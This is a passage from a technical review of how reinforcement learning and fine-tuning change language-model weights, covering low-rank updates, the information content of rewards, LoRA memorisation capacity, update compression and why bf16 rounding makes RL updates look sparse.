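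They call this implicit reward overfitting and argue that the weaker directions raise the reward on training problems without improving the model's general ability. That explanation is most plausible if the model sees the same problems repeatedly. On the first pass through the data, the model earns its reward for a problem before training on it, so memorising that problem cannot raise the reward.

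Four of the five rank-1 models that Ye and colleagues tested also did worse on most benchmarks outside mathematics, which covered general knowledge, instruction following and safety. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with DAPO, using only the rescaled rank-1 part of the update lowered scores on these benchmarks by 3 to 7 points. The fifth model, a Llama model whose training had also included SFT, improved on three of the four benchmarks, and its safety score rose from 45% to 66%.

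Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's other abilities. But their results for a smaller model suggest that the amplified direction may also do damage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.3% on the safety test, a version trained with RL scored 77.4%, and the rank-1 version scored 73.2%. If the first model is the base of the other two, as the names suggest, then adding only the amplified direction lowered its score by 5.1 points, and the model's safe behaviour cannot simply be stored in the weaker directions.

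It is also unclear how much of the remaining update is noise. Ye and colleagues argue that the weaker directions are systematic because their singular values decline at an almost constant rate, but the singular values of a random square matrix decline in much the same way. A run with scrambled rewards, like Altaf's control with scrambled preference labels, would give a better baseline.

### A flatter spectrum in code training

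*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon et al., 2026) found much less concentration in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL to write programs. The ten largest singular values explained only 10–19% of the variance within each layer. Even the largest fifth of the singular values explained less than 80% in every type of weight matrix.

This spectrum describes the difference between two trained models, not an update from the base model. Zheng and colleagues trained both models from the same starting point, one with a reward that required programs to pass every test and one with a looser reward that used only tests with small inputs. If both runs had moved the weights in the same direction to improve at programming, subtracting one model from the other would have removed most of that shared movement and left the noise from both runs.

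The figures are also closer to those of Cai and colleagues than they first appear. In the DAPO updates, the top 1% of directions, about 41 in a matrix with 4,096, accounted for 36.5% of the length. That is only about 13% of the squared norm, the quantity Zheng and colleagues report. Both spectra are far less concentrated than the worked example, which has 99.6% in one direction, but much more concentrated than a random matrix of that size, where the top ten directions would account for about 1% of the squared norm.

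Most of the apparent conflict therefore arises because Zheng and colleagues measured the share of squared norm, while Cai and colleagues measured the performance that one amplified direction could recover. In Cai and colleagues' comparison of training methods, the share of length did not predict recovery, which supports this explanation. Zheng and colleagues also found that the middle layers produced most of the difference in behaviour, even though nearly all layers had changed by similar amounts. The two studies also differ in task and training duration, and separating those effects would take an experiment that changes one at a time.

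### Rank and training pressure

As with LoRA updates, rank cannot measure training pressure, because neither numerical rank nor either version of effective rank depends on the update's length. Numerical rank is even less informative, since it is close to its maximum for almost any update from full fine-tuning.

Effective rank can indicate how consistent the push was, but it also depends on how long training lasted. Suppose each step adds random noise of length 1 to a matrix, along with a steady push of 0.02 in a single rank-1 direction. After 100 steps, the push adds up to 2 and the noise to about 10, so the push's length is about 20% of the update's length. After 10,000 steps, the push adds up to 200 and the noise to about 100, so the share is 89%. The effective rank falls sharply even though the pressure per step never changes.

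Real training may not follow this pattern, because the steady direction can change as the model improves. In the mathematics runs, the rank-1 models were slightly worse than the full models early in training and caught up later, which is consistent with the toy calculation. In the poker run, the two models stayed close throughout. A fifth of the way through, the rank-1 model won 15% of games and the full model won 13%; at the end, they won 62% and 65%. These figures measure recovered performance, and the singular values could have changed differently.

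Training on a broader range of tasks should raise the effective rank if each task pushes the weights in a different direction. Thinking Machines Lab's finding that larger SFT datasets exceed the capacity of low-rank adapters supports this only indirectly, because it concerns the rank needed for training, and a larger dataset is not always broader. To test the effect of breadth, researchers could train the same base model on one task in one run and on several tasks in another, with the same number of steps and a scrambled-reward control for each run.

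## How many bits a training run writes into a model

Rank counts the directions in which an update changes each matrix. Another measure, from information theory, is the number of bits that training could have written into the weights. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so *n* bits can single out one of 2ⁿ possibilities. Schulman used this measure to explain why a rank-1 adapter can match full fine-tuning in RL. If he is right, an RL run can specify far less about a model than an SFT run on the same amount of text.

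### One advantage per response

In SFT, every token of an example carries some information about the text the developer wants. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, which is the SFT loss in different units. The total loss over a first pass through a dataset, measured in bits, is therefore the number of bits needed to store the dataset using the model's predictions. Thinking Machines Lab puts the usual figure at about 1 bit per token, so a 1,000-token example supplies up to 1,000 bits. The model will normally absorb less, because it can learn a task without memorising the examples.

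Policy-gradient methods, the family of RL methods that includes GRPO, change the weights after each response in proportion to

$$G = A\,\nabla \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the response y more probable. The advantage A sets how far the weights move and whether they move along that direction or against it. The model writes y before the reward function scores it, so the gradient depends only on the prompt, the current model and the luck of sampling. Any new information about the reward has to come through A. In symbols,

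$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

where R is the unknown reward function, I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and H is the entropy, the average number of bits in an outcome. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit and a ten-point score at most 3.3, however long the response or large the model.

For the lab's MATH run, this gives a limit of 320,000 bits, one for each response. The rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter can hold about 6 million bits, 19 times that limit. The lab makes the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with RL. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of 5.3 million responses and at most 5.3 million bits, or about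 670 kilobytes. The lab predicts that low-rank LoRA could reproduce the result.

Schulman limits the claim to policy gradients. An RL method that also trained the model to predict its surroundings could learn much more from each attempt.

The limit also covers only information about the reward. The tokens the model randomly samples affect the gradient, and therefore the weights, so recording the update weight by weight could take far more than 320,000 bits. But anyone with the base model, training code, prompts, random seed and list of rewards could repeat the run and get the same update, provided the software is deterministic.

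### Why most rewards carry less than a bit

A right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. For a success rate p, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the values for groups of eight responses, which correspond to the first three rows below.

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per response |
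|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 12.5% | 3.00 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A rare success is very informative, but nearly all the other responses are predictable failures that provide little information. If the model in the MATH run had succeeded only 1% of the time, 320,000 responses would have supplied at most about 26,000 bits. A model that never succeeds learns nothing, as in the silent groups described earlier.

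Repeated attempts at one problem lower the total further, because an ideal observer who remembers the first correct answer to a mathematics problem could predict the rewards for all later attempts. The rewards for a problem therefore carry no more information than its answer. If a typical answer takes 10 bits to specify, the rewards for the 10,000 problems in the MATH run carry at most 100,000 bits, however many responses the model writes.

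### Measuring the capacity of an adapter

The comparison with 3 million parameters depends on how many bits a LoRA parameter can hold. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a set of 2,048, so it carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can encode a training sequence in fewer than 704 bits only if it has stored something about that sequence. A model that encodes it in 100 bits has stored 604. Tan and colleagues added up the stored bits for training sets of different sizes and took the largest total as the capacity.

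They ran their longest tests on a model with only 2.2 million parameters:

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward matrices | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention matrices | 37,000 | 2.03 |

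Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figures were still rising when training stopped. The lab's assumption of 2 bits therefore looks about right, although nobody has measured this on a model as large as Llama-3.1-8B.

Capacity also depends on where the adapter is placed and how the network's outputs are scaled. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the feed-forward matrices stored more than four times as much data as one of the same size on the attention matrices. An adapter on a randomly initialised network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, but this rose to 3.23 when Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that scales the network's output scores. That is slightly more than the same adapter stored on a pretrained network, so an adapter does not need the base model's knowledge to store arbitrary data.

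These measurements also affect estimates of how much information pretraining writes into a model. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, and estimates 3 bits of capacity per token. That implies about 30 bits per parameter, which is closer to the space a parameter takes up in the model file than to the amount of information training can store in it. At 3.95 bits per parameter, the capacity would be about 0.4 bits per token.

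### What SFT and GRPO stored

Tan and colleagues then compared how much of this capacity SFT and GRPO use. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with each method, making three passes over 2,000 prompts. GRPO sampled eight answers to each prompt per pass.

On the first task, adding three-digit numbers, both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. Tan and colleagues estimated how much the adapters had stored about their particular training examples by comparing how well each model could encode its training answers and answers to unseen problems. After correcting for differences in difficulty between the two sets, they found that SFT had stored about 193 bits and GRPO about 57. Both amounts are tiny compared with the adapter's capacity of over 4 million bits, and GRPO's 48,000 rewards could have supplied up to 48,000 bits.

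The second task was reading a field from a personnel record in the prompt. Among the records, Tan and colleagues planted questions about secret codes that appeared only as training answers, so the model had to store the codes to answer correctly. The model stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in eight-digit codes when trained with SFT, and none of either when trained with GRPO.

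The result for eight-digit secrets agrees with Schulman's argument. The model never guessed one, so its reward was always zero, and a reward that never varies carries no information. With two-digit secrets, GRPO fell well short of the limit. One correct guess would give an ideal learner all 6.6 bits of a two-digit secret. GRPO guessed one of these secrets correctly ten times, but the number of bits the model needed to encode it fell by only 0.48. GRPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, which could explain part of the shortfall.

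The experiment therefore supports the argument's upper limit on how much RL stores, but shows that this limit is a poor estimate of the amount stored. It covers two artificial tasks and one very small model.

In a Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tested the related prediction that rewards with more information should require higher-rank adapters. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with a reward for the final answer, for each reasoning step or for each token. The per-token reward came from a larger model. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in all three cases. With the final-answer reward, accuracy was 55.0% at rank 1 and 55.3% with full fine-tuning. Gernitis concludes that the amount of information in the reward does not determine the rank needed.

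The runs were probably too short to show that. Each had 100 steps of 16 responses, with at most 1,536 tokens per response. At one bit per token, even the densest reward would have supplied no more than 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 1.1 million parameters and should hold roughly 2 million bits, so the rewards would barely have filled it. The accuracies also come from only 100 test problems, and accuracy later fell to zero in the models trained with the per-step reward.

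### Compressing the finished update

Compressing an update also gives an upper bound on the information in it. If a much smaller file still turns the base model into one that behaves like the tuned model, the file contains everything needed for that behaviour.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept only the sign of each weight's change and one scale for the whole matrix:

$$\Delta W \approx \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta W)$$

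The scale α starts as the average size of the changes in the matrix. A short training run then adjusts the scales so that the compressed model's outputs match the tuned model's. For Llama 2-7B, compression reduces the storage for each tuned version from 13.48 to 1.24 gigabytes. The smaller figure includes layers that Liu and colleagues left uncompressed.

The table shows the results for Llama 2-7B Chat. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten. The last row shows the model with only the strongest 128 directions of each matrix's update, which take about as much storage as one bit per weight.

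| Version | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.6 | 39.0 | – |
| Full update | 22.7 | 45.3 | 6.56 |
| Signs, with average scale | 18.3 | 41.1 | 6.31 |
| Signs, with adjusted scale | 20.2 | 45.0 | 6.47 |
| Rank-128 part of the update | 17.8 | 43.9 | 5.68 |

Keeping only the signs of the weight changes, with adjusted scales, preserved 94% of the gain on TruthfulQA but about 73% of the gain on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues report similarly small losses across 17 tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters.

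If the changes in a weight matrix follow a normal distribution, compressing them to their signs and a single average magnitude leaves an error whose norm is about 60% of the update's. An error of that size does little harm to the model's behaviour here, which is another reason to distrust weight distance as a measure of behaviour.

Later methods compress further. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) deletes 95% of the changes in a 7-billion-parameter model and stores the rest in 4 bits each. It reports a compression ratio of 80 and an average score of 45.6, compared with 45.4 for the full update and 41.9 for BitDelta. The ratio includes 0.2 bits per weight for the remaining values but leaves out their positions. Storing arbitrary positions would take another 0.29 bits per weight, so the ratio is accurate only if the positions can be regenerated, for example from a random seed.

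Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov gave each row or column its own scale and tested the method on newer models. Their compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 70.2% on five benchmarks, slightly above the full model's 69.3%. This is weak evidence that the compressed file preserves what fine-tuning added. Three of the five benchmarks also appear in *BitDelta*, where Liu and colleagues warn that base models already do well on such benchmarks, so the update may contribute little to a high score.

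The amount of training affects how well an update compresses. *D-QRELO* (2026) reports that SFT on larger datasets produces larger weight changes and larger singular values, which increase compression errors, and that earlier compression methods lose much of their performance on such models. But a limit of one bit per weight mainly reflects the size of the model, so the same training data would seem to write ten times as many bits into a 70-billion-parameter model as into a 7-billion-parameter one.

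### The shortest program that does the job

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that one bit per weight greatly overstates the information in fine-tuning. SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study, has about 3 billion weights, so an update stored at one bit per weight takes about 3 billion bits. The GSM8K training data compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that contains the data and repeats the training is about a hundred times shorter than that update.

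The researchers use program length to define the complexity of a task. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\,\mathrm{length}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter. The model's weights and standard software libraries do not count towards the program's length. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. How short the program must be is a matter of judgement, and the researchers decline to set a threshold.

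No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the reported scores are the best found at each length after trying many programs. The tests covered GSM8K, English-to-French translation and instruction following on SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. For translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

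Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance. Task complexity allows for this, because a higher target can require a longer program. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with 1.2 million bits, and going from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits as reaching 72.2%.

The researchers also compared SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B before and after their developers' post-training. To reach its best score, the pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for instruction following. The pretrained SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs of under a kilobyte were enough for strong performance. Post-training therefore seems to make abilities much easier to reach, even when a longer program could already bring them out of the pretrained model.

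The size of this fall is less certain. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and instruction following, which the researchers say could explain part of the fall. The 6.2 gigabytes also equals about 16 bits for each of SmolLM3's weights, so this program probably stores a complete tuned copy of the model. If the tuning used the 30 million bits of training data, a program that stored the data and repeated the tuning would take less than a hundredth of the space. All the lengths before and after post-training are upper limits, so the difference between them does not measure how many bits post-training wrote.

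### Few bits can make a large difference

A training run that supplies few bits can still change a model a lot. Suppose a base model answers half of all medical questions like a careful doctor and half like a fraud selling supplements. One bit is enough to make the model answer like the fraud every time. If the base model sounded like the fraud only once in 1,000 answers, this would take about 10 bits. The number of bits depends on how rare the behaviour was in the base model, not on how different it is from the alternatives or how much harm it does.

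The mathematics results are consistent with this. The 13 parameters that raised GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 91% contain only 416 bits, even at 32 bits each. In the task-complexity experiments, the shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, which change no weights.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, tries to explain why RL can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten steps. Its answer resembles Morris and colleagues' explanation for their 13-parameter result, which is that the reward concerns only success at the task. The essay argues that the base model must already be close to the desired behaviour, since RL could never supply enough bits to teach a language from scratch. It adds that a small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour, especially in large models.

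The essay's comparison of RL with SFT on a model's own successful responses is weaker evidence than it looks. The essay points out that SFT does worse even though it has a loss on every token. But by Schulman's accounting, both methods receive the same information, because the model wrote the text itself and the only new information is which responses succeeded. The difference in performance must come from how the methods use that information. For example, RL also makes failed responses less likely, while this kind of SFT discards them.

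The number of bits a run supplies therefore limits how specific its training pressure can be. With 10 bits, training can select among about 1,000 behaviours, and with 320,000 bits it can select among up to 2^320,000. The reward's entropy limits only what the reward selects, not the random changes from sampling, which could also alter other behaviour.

A model can also absorb many bits with little visible effect. In Tan and colleagues' personnel-record task, the SFT and GRPO models both answered every ordinary test question correctly. But with the eight-digit secrets, SFT also wrote about 570 extra bits into its adapter, which only a test that asked for the secrets would reveal.

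## Why reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged

BitDelta and similar methods compress an update by discarding part of it. After RL, most of the update seems to be missing already, because most weights in the saved model have the same value as in the base model. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|\theta_1 - \theta_0\|_0}{n}$$

where n is the number of weights and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries of the update that are not zero. They treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

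In ten released models trained with RL or with preference methods such as DPO, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the three models they checked. The table gives some of the results:

| Model | Training method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME, RL with rewards for reasoning steps | 77.0% |
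| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO, a preference method | 96.0% |

R1-Zero's figure is high even though DeepSeek trained it for thousands of steps, with no SFT beforehand.

The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, which fits the nearly full rank of these updates. The exception was the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the signals between layers and hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that RL trains a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model inactive, and suggest that this could be why RL preserves earlier abilities better than SFT.

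A stored weight can stay the same even though training pushes it at every step, so sparsity may not measure how many weights the new behaviour uses.

### How rounding hides small steps

Developers usually store models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format. Its 7 fraction bits give 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. If training moves the weight by less than half that gap, 0.00006, rounding returns it to its old value.

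RL runs often use Adam with a learning rate of about 0.000001, so each step moves a weight by at most about that much, which is too little to change the stored bf16 number. If the training software keeps the weights only in bf16, steps this small never change them. RL software typically avoids this by keeping a second copy of the weights in float32, which has 23 fraction bits, and rounding it to bf16 whenever the model runs. Small steps add up in the float32 copy, and about 60 steps in the same direction change the bf16 number.

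If the direction changes at random from step to step, it takes far longer. The table shows how many weights of size 0.02 would have a new bf16 value after steps of 0.000001:

| Updates | Changed, with a steady push | Changed, with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 54% |

Two runs with the same learning rate and number of steps can therefore have very different sparsity. A steady but very weak push would also leave a stored weight unchanged for a long time. If each update moved the weight by 2% of the learning rate, the stored value would take about 3,000 updates to change.

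Rounding also explains why the stored layer-normalisation weights stay unchanged. Many of these are close to 1, where the gaps between bf16 values are 32 to 64 times as wide as at 0.02. Even if every update moved these weights in the same direction, their stored values would take 2,000 to 4,000 steps to change.

### Dense gradients and sparse changes

In large RL systems, one group of machines updates the weights and must keep sending them to another group, which generates the responses. Sending only the weights that changed saves bandwidth, so engineers have a practical reason to count how many change.

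In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the stored bf16 values stayed the same. In a live system with a 7-billion-parameter model, sending only the changed values reduced the transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes, and the receiving machines rebuilt the weights exactly.

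The dense gradients are evidence against the idea that most weights are inactive. Mukherjee and colleagues inferred from saved copies of the model that about 70% of its weights never changed during one PRIME run. Copies saved in bf16 cannot show that a weight never changed, because they do not record movement below the rounding threshold.

Weight sizes explain why sparsity is so similar across models. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical Adam step can immediately change a weight's bf16 value only if the weight's magnitude is below about 0.0008. In the five models, 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than that.

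The 99% figure covers a single step, so it is not comparable with Mukherjee and colleagues' figures for whole training runs. Over eight steps, more than 98% of weights still remained unchanged.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared number formats directly. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO and counted the weights that changed between one transfer to the response-writing machines and the next:

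| Number format | Fraction bits | Weights changed per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 10 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

The same training left either 0.5% or 99.9% of the weights unchanged, depending only on the format in which they were stored. The higher figure was for bf16, and four other RL set-ups gave similar bf16 results. In models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of bf16 weights stayed the same in each transfer.

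Even so few changes can affect nearly everything the model computes. If 0.6% of weights change, a row of 4,096 would contain about 25 changed weights, all of which affect that row's output. In a typical transfer, only 5% to 6% of the model's blocks of weights had no changes. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, 98% of the expert blocks changed at every one of ten transfers, so the changes were not limited to the experts it uses most.

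Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether sparsity contributes to RL's success by training in float32. Miahi and Belilovsky report that this eliminated the sparsity, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *The Path Not Taken* that task performance did not improve. RL therefore does not need sparse updates to work, and rounding did not appear to limit its performance.

### Training on the model's own text

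Rounding affects SFT as well as RL, so it cannot explain by itself why the two differ. Mukherjee and colleagues' most useful experiment changes the source of the training text. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write answers, kept the correct ones and used them for ordinary SFT. They compared the result with other models trained on the model's own text or on text from outside:

| Training | Source of text | Weights unchanged |
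|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | its own correct answers | 91.2% |
| SFT in repeated rounds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | its own correct answers | 69.4% |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | outside | 6.8% |
| DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | outside | 6.8% |
| DPO, Zephyr 7B | outside | 7.7% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | outside, but the model had first had SFT on similar data | 81.4% |

SFT updates were sparse when the model trained on its own answers, and DPO updates were dense when the training text was unfamiliar to the model. Sparsity depended much more on how likely the model was to produce the training text than on the training method.

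Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a model needs little change to learn from text it already finds probable. But small gradients alone don't explain the unchanged weights, because Adam rescales them. A better explanation is that the gradients from a model's own text mostly cancel. As shown earlier, the gradient of the log-probability averages exactly zero over responses sampled from the model. Training on only the correct responses makes this average nonzero, but much of each step is still noise. Gradients from outside text don't cancel in this way, so they can move weights in the same direction for many steps.

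This result fits the table of steady and random pushes, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the text, which would require matching both the learning rate and the number of updates. Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on released models and do not give the learning rates for these comparisons. Learning rates could also explain part of the wider gap between SFT and RL. Miahi and Belilovsky found that RL became unstable above a learning rate of about five millionths, while SFT usually runs at higher rates.

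Most weights can stay unchanged even when the training text comes from an earlier version of the model. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained a model on responses it had generated up to 31 steps earlier, more than 98.5% of the weights still stayed the same at each step.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the effect of the KL penalty. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

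### Counting changes exactly

The tolerance of 0.00001 in the original measurements is wider than the gap between bf16 values for weights smaller than about 0.002. A small weight can therefore change and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by making the tolerance proportional to the weight. They count a weight as unchanged if

$$|\hat{w} - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

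Different bf16 values are always at least about 0.4% apart, so only identical values pass.

The choice can make a large difference. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance on two models that Zhu and colleagues measured with the proportional one. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated their own measurements with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is nearly exact:

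| Model after RL or preference training | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, exact or nearly exact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Using their exact measure, Zhu and colleagues found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. In the fairest comparison, both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar mathematics scores. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3%. The methods still differ, but by less than the first measurements suggested.

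The two ranges do not separate every RL model from every SFT model. Even with the fixed tolerance, which raises the share of weights counted as unchanged, Wu and colleagues found an RL model with only 46.5% of its weights unchanged. They also found an SFT model with 60.4% unchanged.

Long training reduces sparsity. Zhu and colleagues measured several models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Three ordinary RL runs left 46% to 54% of the weights unchanged, while two versions of a run lasting more than 3,000 steps left 38% and 36%. The long runs also used a wider mix of tasks, which could account for some of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues had seen sparsity level off at around 80% during a PRIME run, but the longer runs make a fixed floor doubtful. In checkpoints from another RL run, Wu and colleagues saw sparsity fall gradually while accuracy went up and down, so the number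 of changed weights did not track accuracy.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared, though they do not give figures. The rounding calculation predicts this. If each step were ten times as large, the stored value of a weight of 0.02 would change after about six updates in the same direction instead of 60.

### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the cause. Their training software keeps the optimiser's running averages and adds up gradients in float32, so repeated updates in the same direction should eventually change the stored weight. Rounding explains why a single step disappears, but not why thousands of steps add up to a small change in some weights and not in others.

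They also found that the changed weights formed stripes along the rows of some attention matrices and the columns of others. This happened in five RL runs that started from the same base model but used different data and training methods. The stripes appeared early and stayed in the same places as more weights changed.

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates". The first is a limit on how far each RL step can move the output distribution. RL raises the probability of responses that the model already writes, instead of pulling it towards outside text, so the KL divergence between the model before and after one step stays small. If that divergence is at most K, and every direction in which the weights move has a Fisher sensitivity of at least μ, then for a small step

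$$\|\Delta\theta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

The second gate is the structure of the pretrained weights. According to Zhu and colleagues, it steers the small steps away from each matrix's principal directions (the singular directions with the largest singular values) and towards directions that affect the outputs less. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes, so the pattern is visible only in the larger ones.

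The first gate explains little about distance. As in the earlier two-weight example, a small KL divergence still allows a long step along an insensitive direction, and the limit on its length grows without bound as μ approaches zero. Adam with a low learning rate limits the step far more tightly, in SFT as well as RL. The first gate's limit also applies to each step separately, so the total divergence from the base model can keep growing, as it did throughout one of Zhu and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty.

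For the second gate, Zhu and colleagues cite a theorem that a small update can turn a matrix's principal directions only slightly. If the gap between the last principal singular value and the next one is γ, then

$$\sin(\text{angle}) \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\gamma}$$

where ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm. This is true of any short update, whether it comes from SFT or RL, so it does not show that RL avoids these directions. Zhu and colleagues did find that the principal directions turned much less after RL than after SFT, but SFT updates are usually much longer.

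Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether RL avoids "principal weights", the largest entries in a version of the matrix rebuilt from only its top singular directions. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and changed weights of small magnitude more often. When they excluded principal weights that were also small, the remaining ones overlapped even less with the weights RL changed.

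Rounding alone could produce all these results. Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need to move further before their bf16 values change. Leaving out the small principal weights raises the average size of the rest. Comparing movements in the float32 copy would show whether training moves principal weights less or whether rounding only hides more of their movement.

### Changing the weights without changing the function

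Zhu and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from rewriting two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. In an attention layer, the value matrix produces a set of numbers V, which the layer mixes and then passes to the output matrix W. Rotating both by the same matrix R changes nearly all their entries, but the rotations cancel:

$$(VR)(WR)^\top = V R R^\top W^\top = V W^\top$$

One layer received only this rotation, and the other also received a reordering of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. The model still computed exactly the same function.

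After RL, Zhu and colleagues compared the changed weights with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two rewritten layers but stayed high in all the others. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where the changes appear.

The experiment shows that the positions depend on how the base model's weights are represented. However, a rotation also mixes large and small weights, so it changes which weights can easily cross the rounding threshold. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the model's structure from the effect of weight size.

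This result is stronger evidence against the idea that the changed weights form a subnetwork specific to the new behaviour. The original and rewritten models behave identically before training and learn from the same kind of reward, but RL changes different weights in the rewritten layers. Which weights change therefore depends on their starting values as well as on what the model learns.

Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts its adapters from the principal directions. In RL on two models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, PiSSA was no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. They take this as a sign that RL works badly along principal directions, but the collapse may come from larger steps, because PiSSA's thin matrices start with large values and the same learning rate can change their product more. TinyLoRA is also a counterexample,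 because RL worked well with it even though it acts only through each matrix's top two singular directions.

### Training only some of the weights

If the changed weights are a special subnetwork, training them alone should be enough. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this once with DPO and once with PRIME. They recorded which weights had changed in a finished run, then returned to the base model and repeated the training with all other weights frozen.

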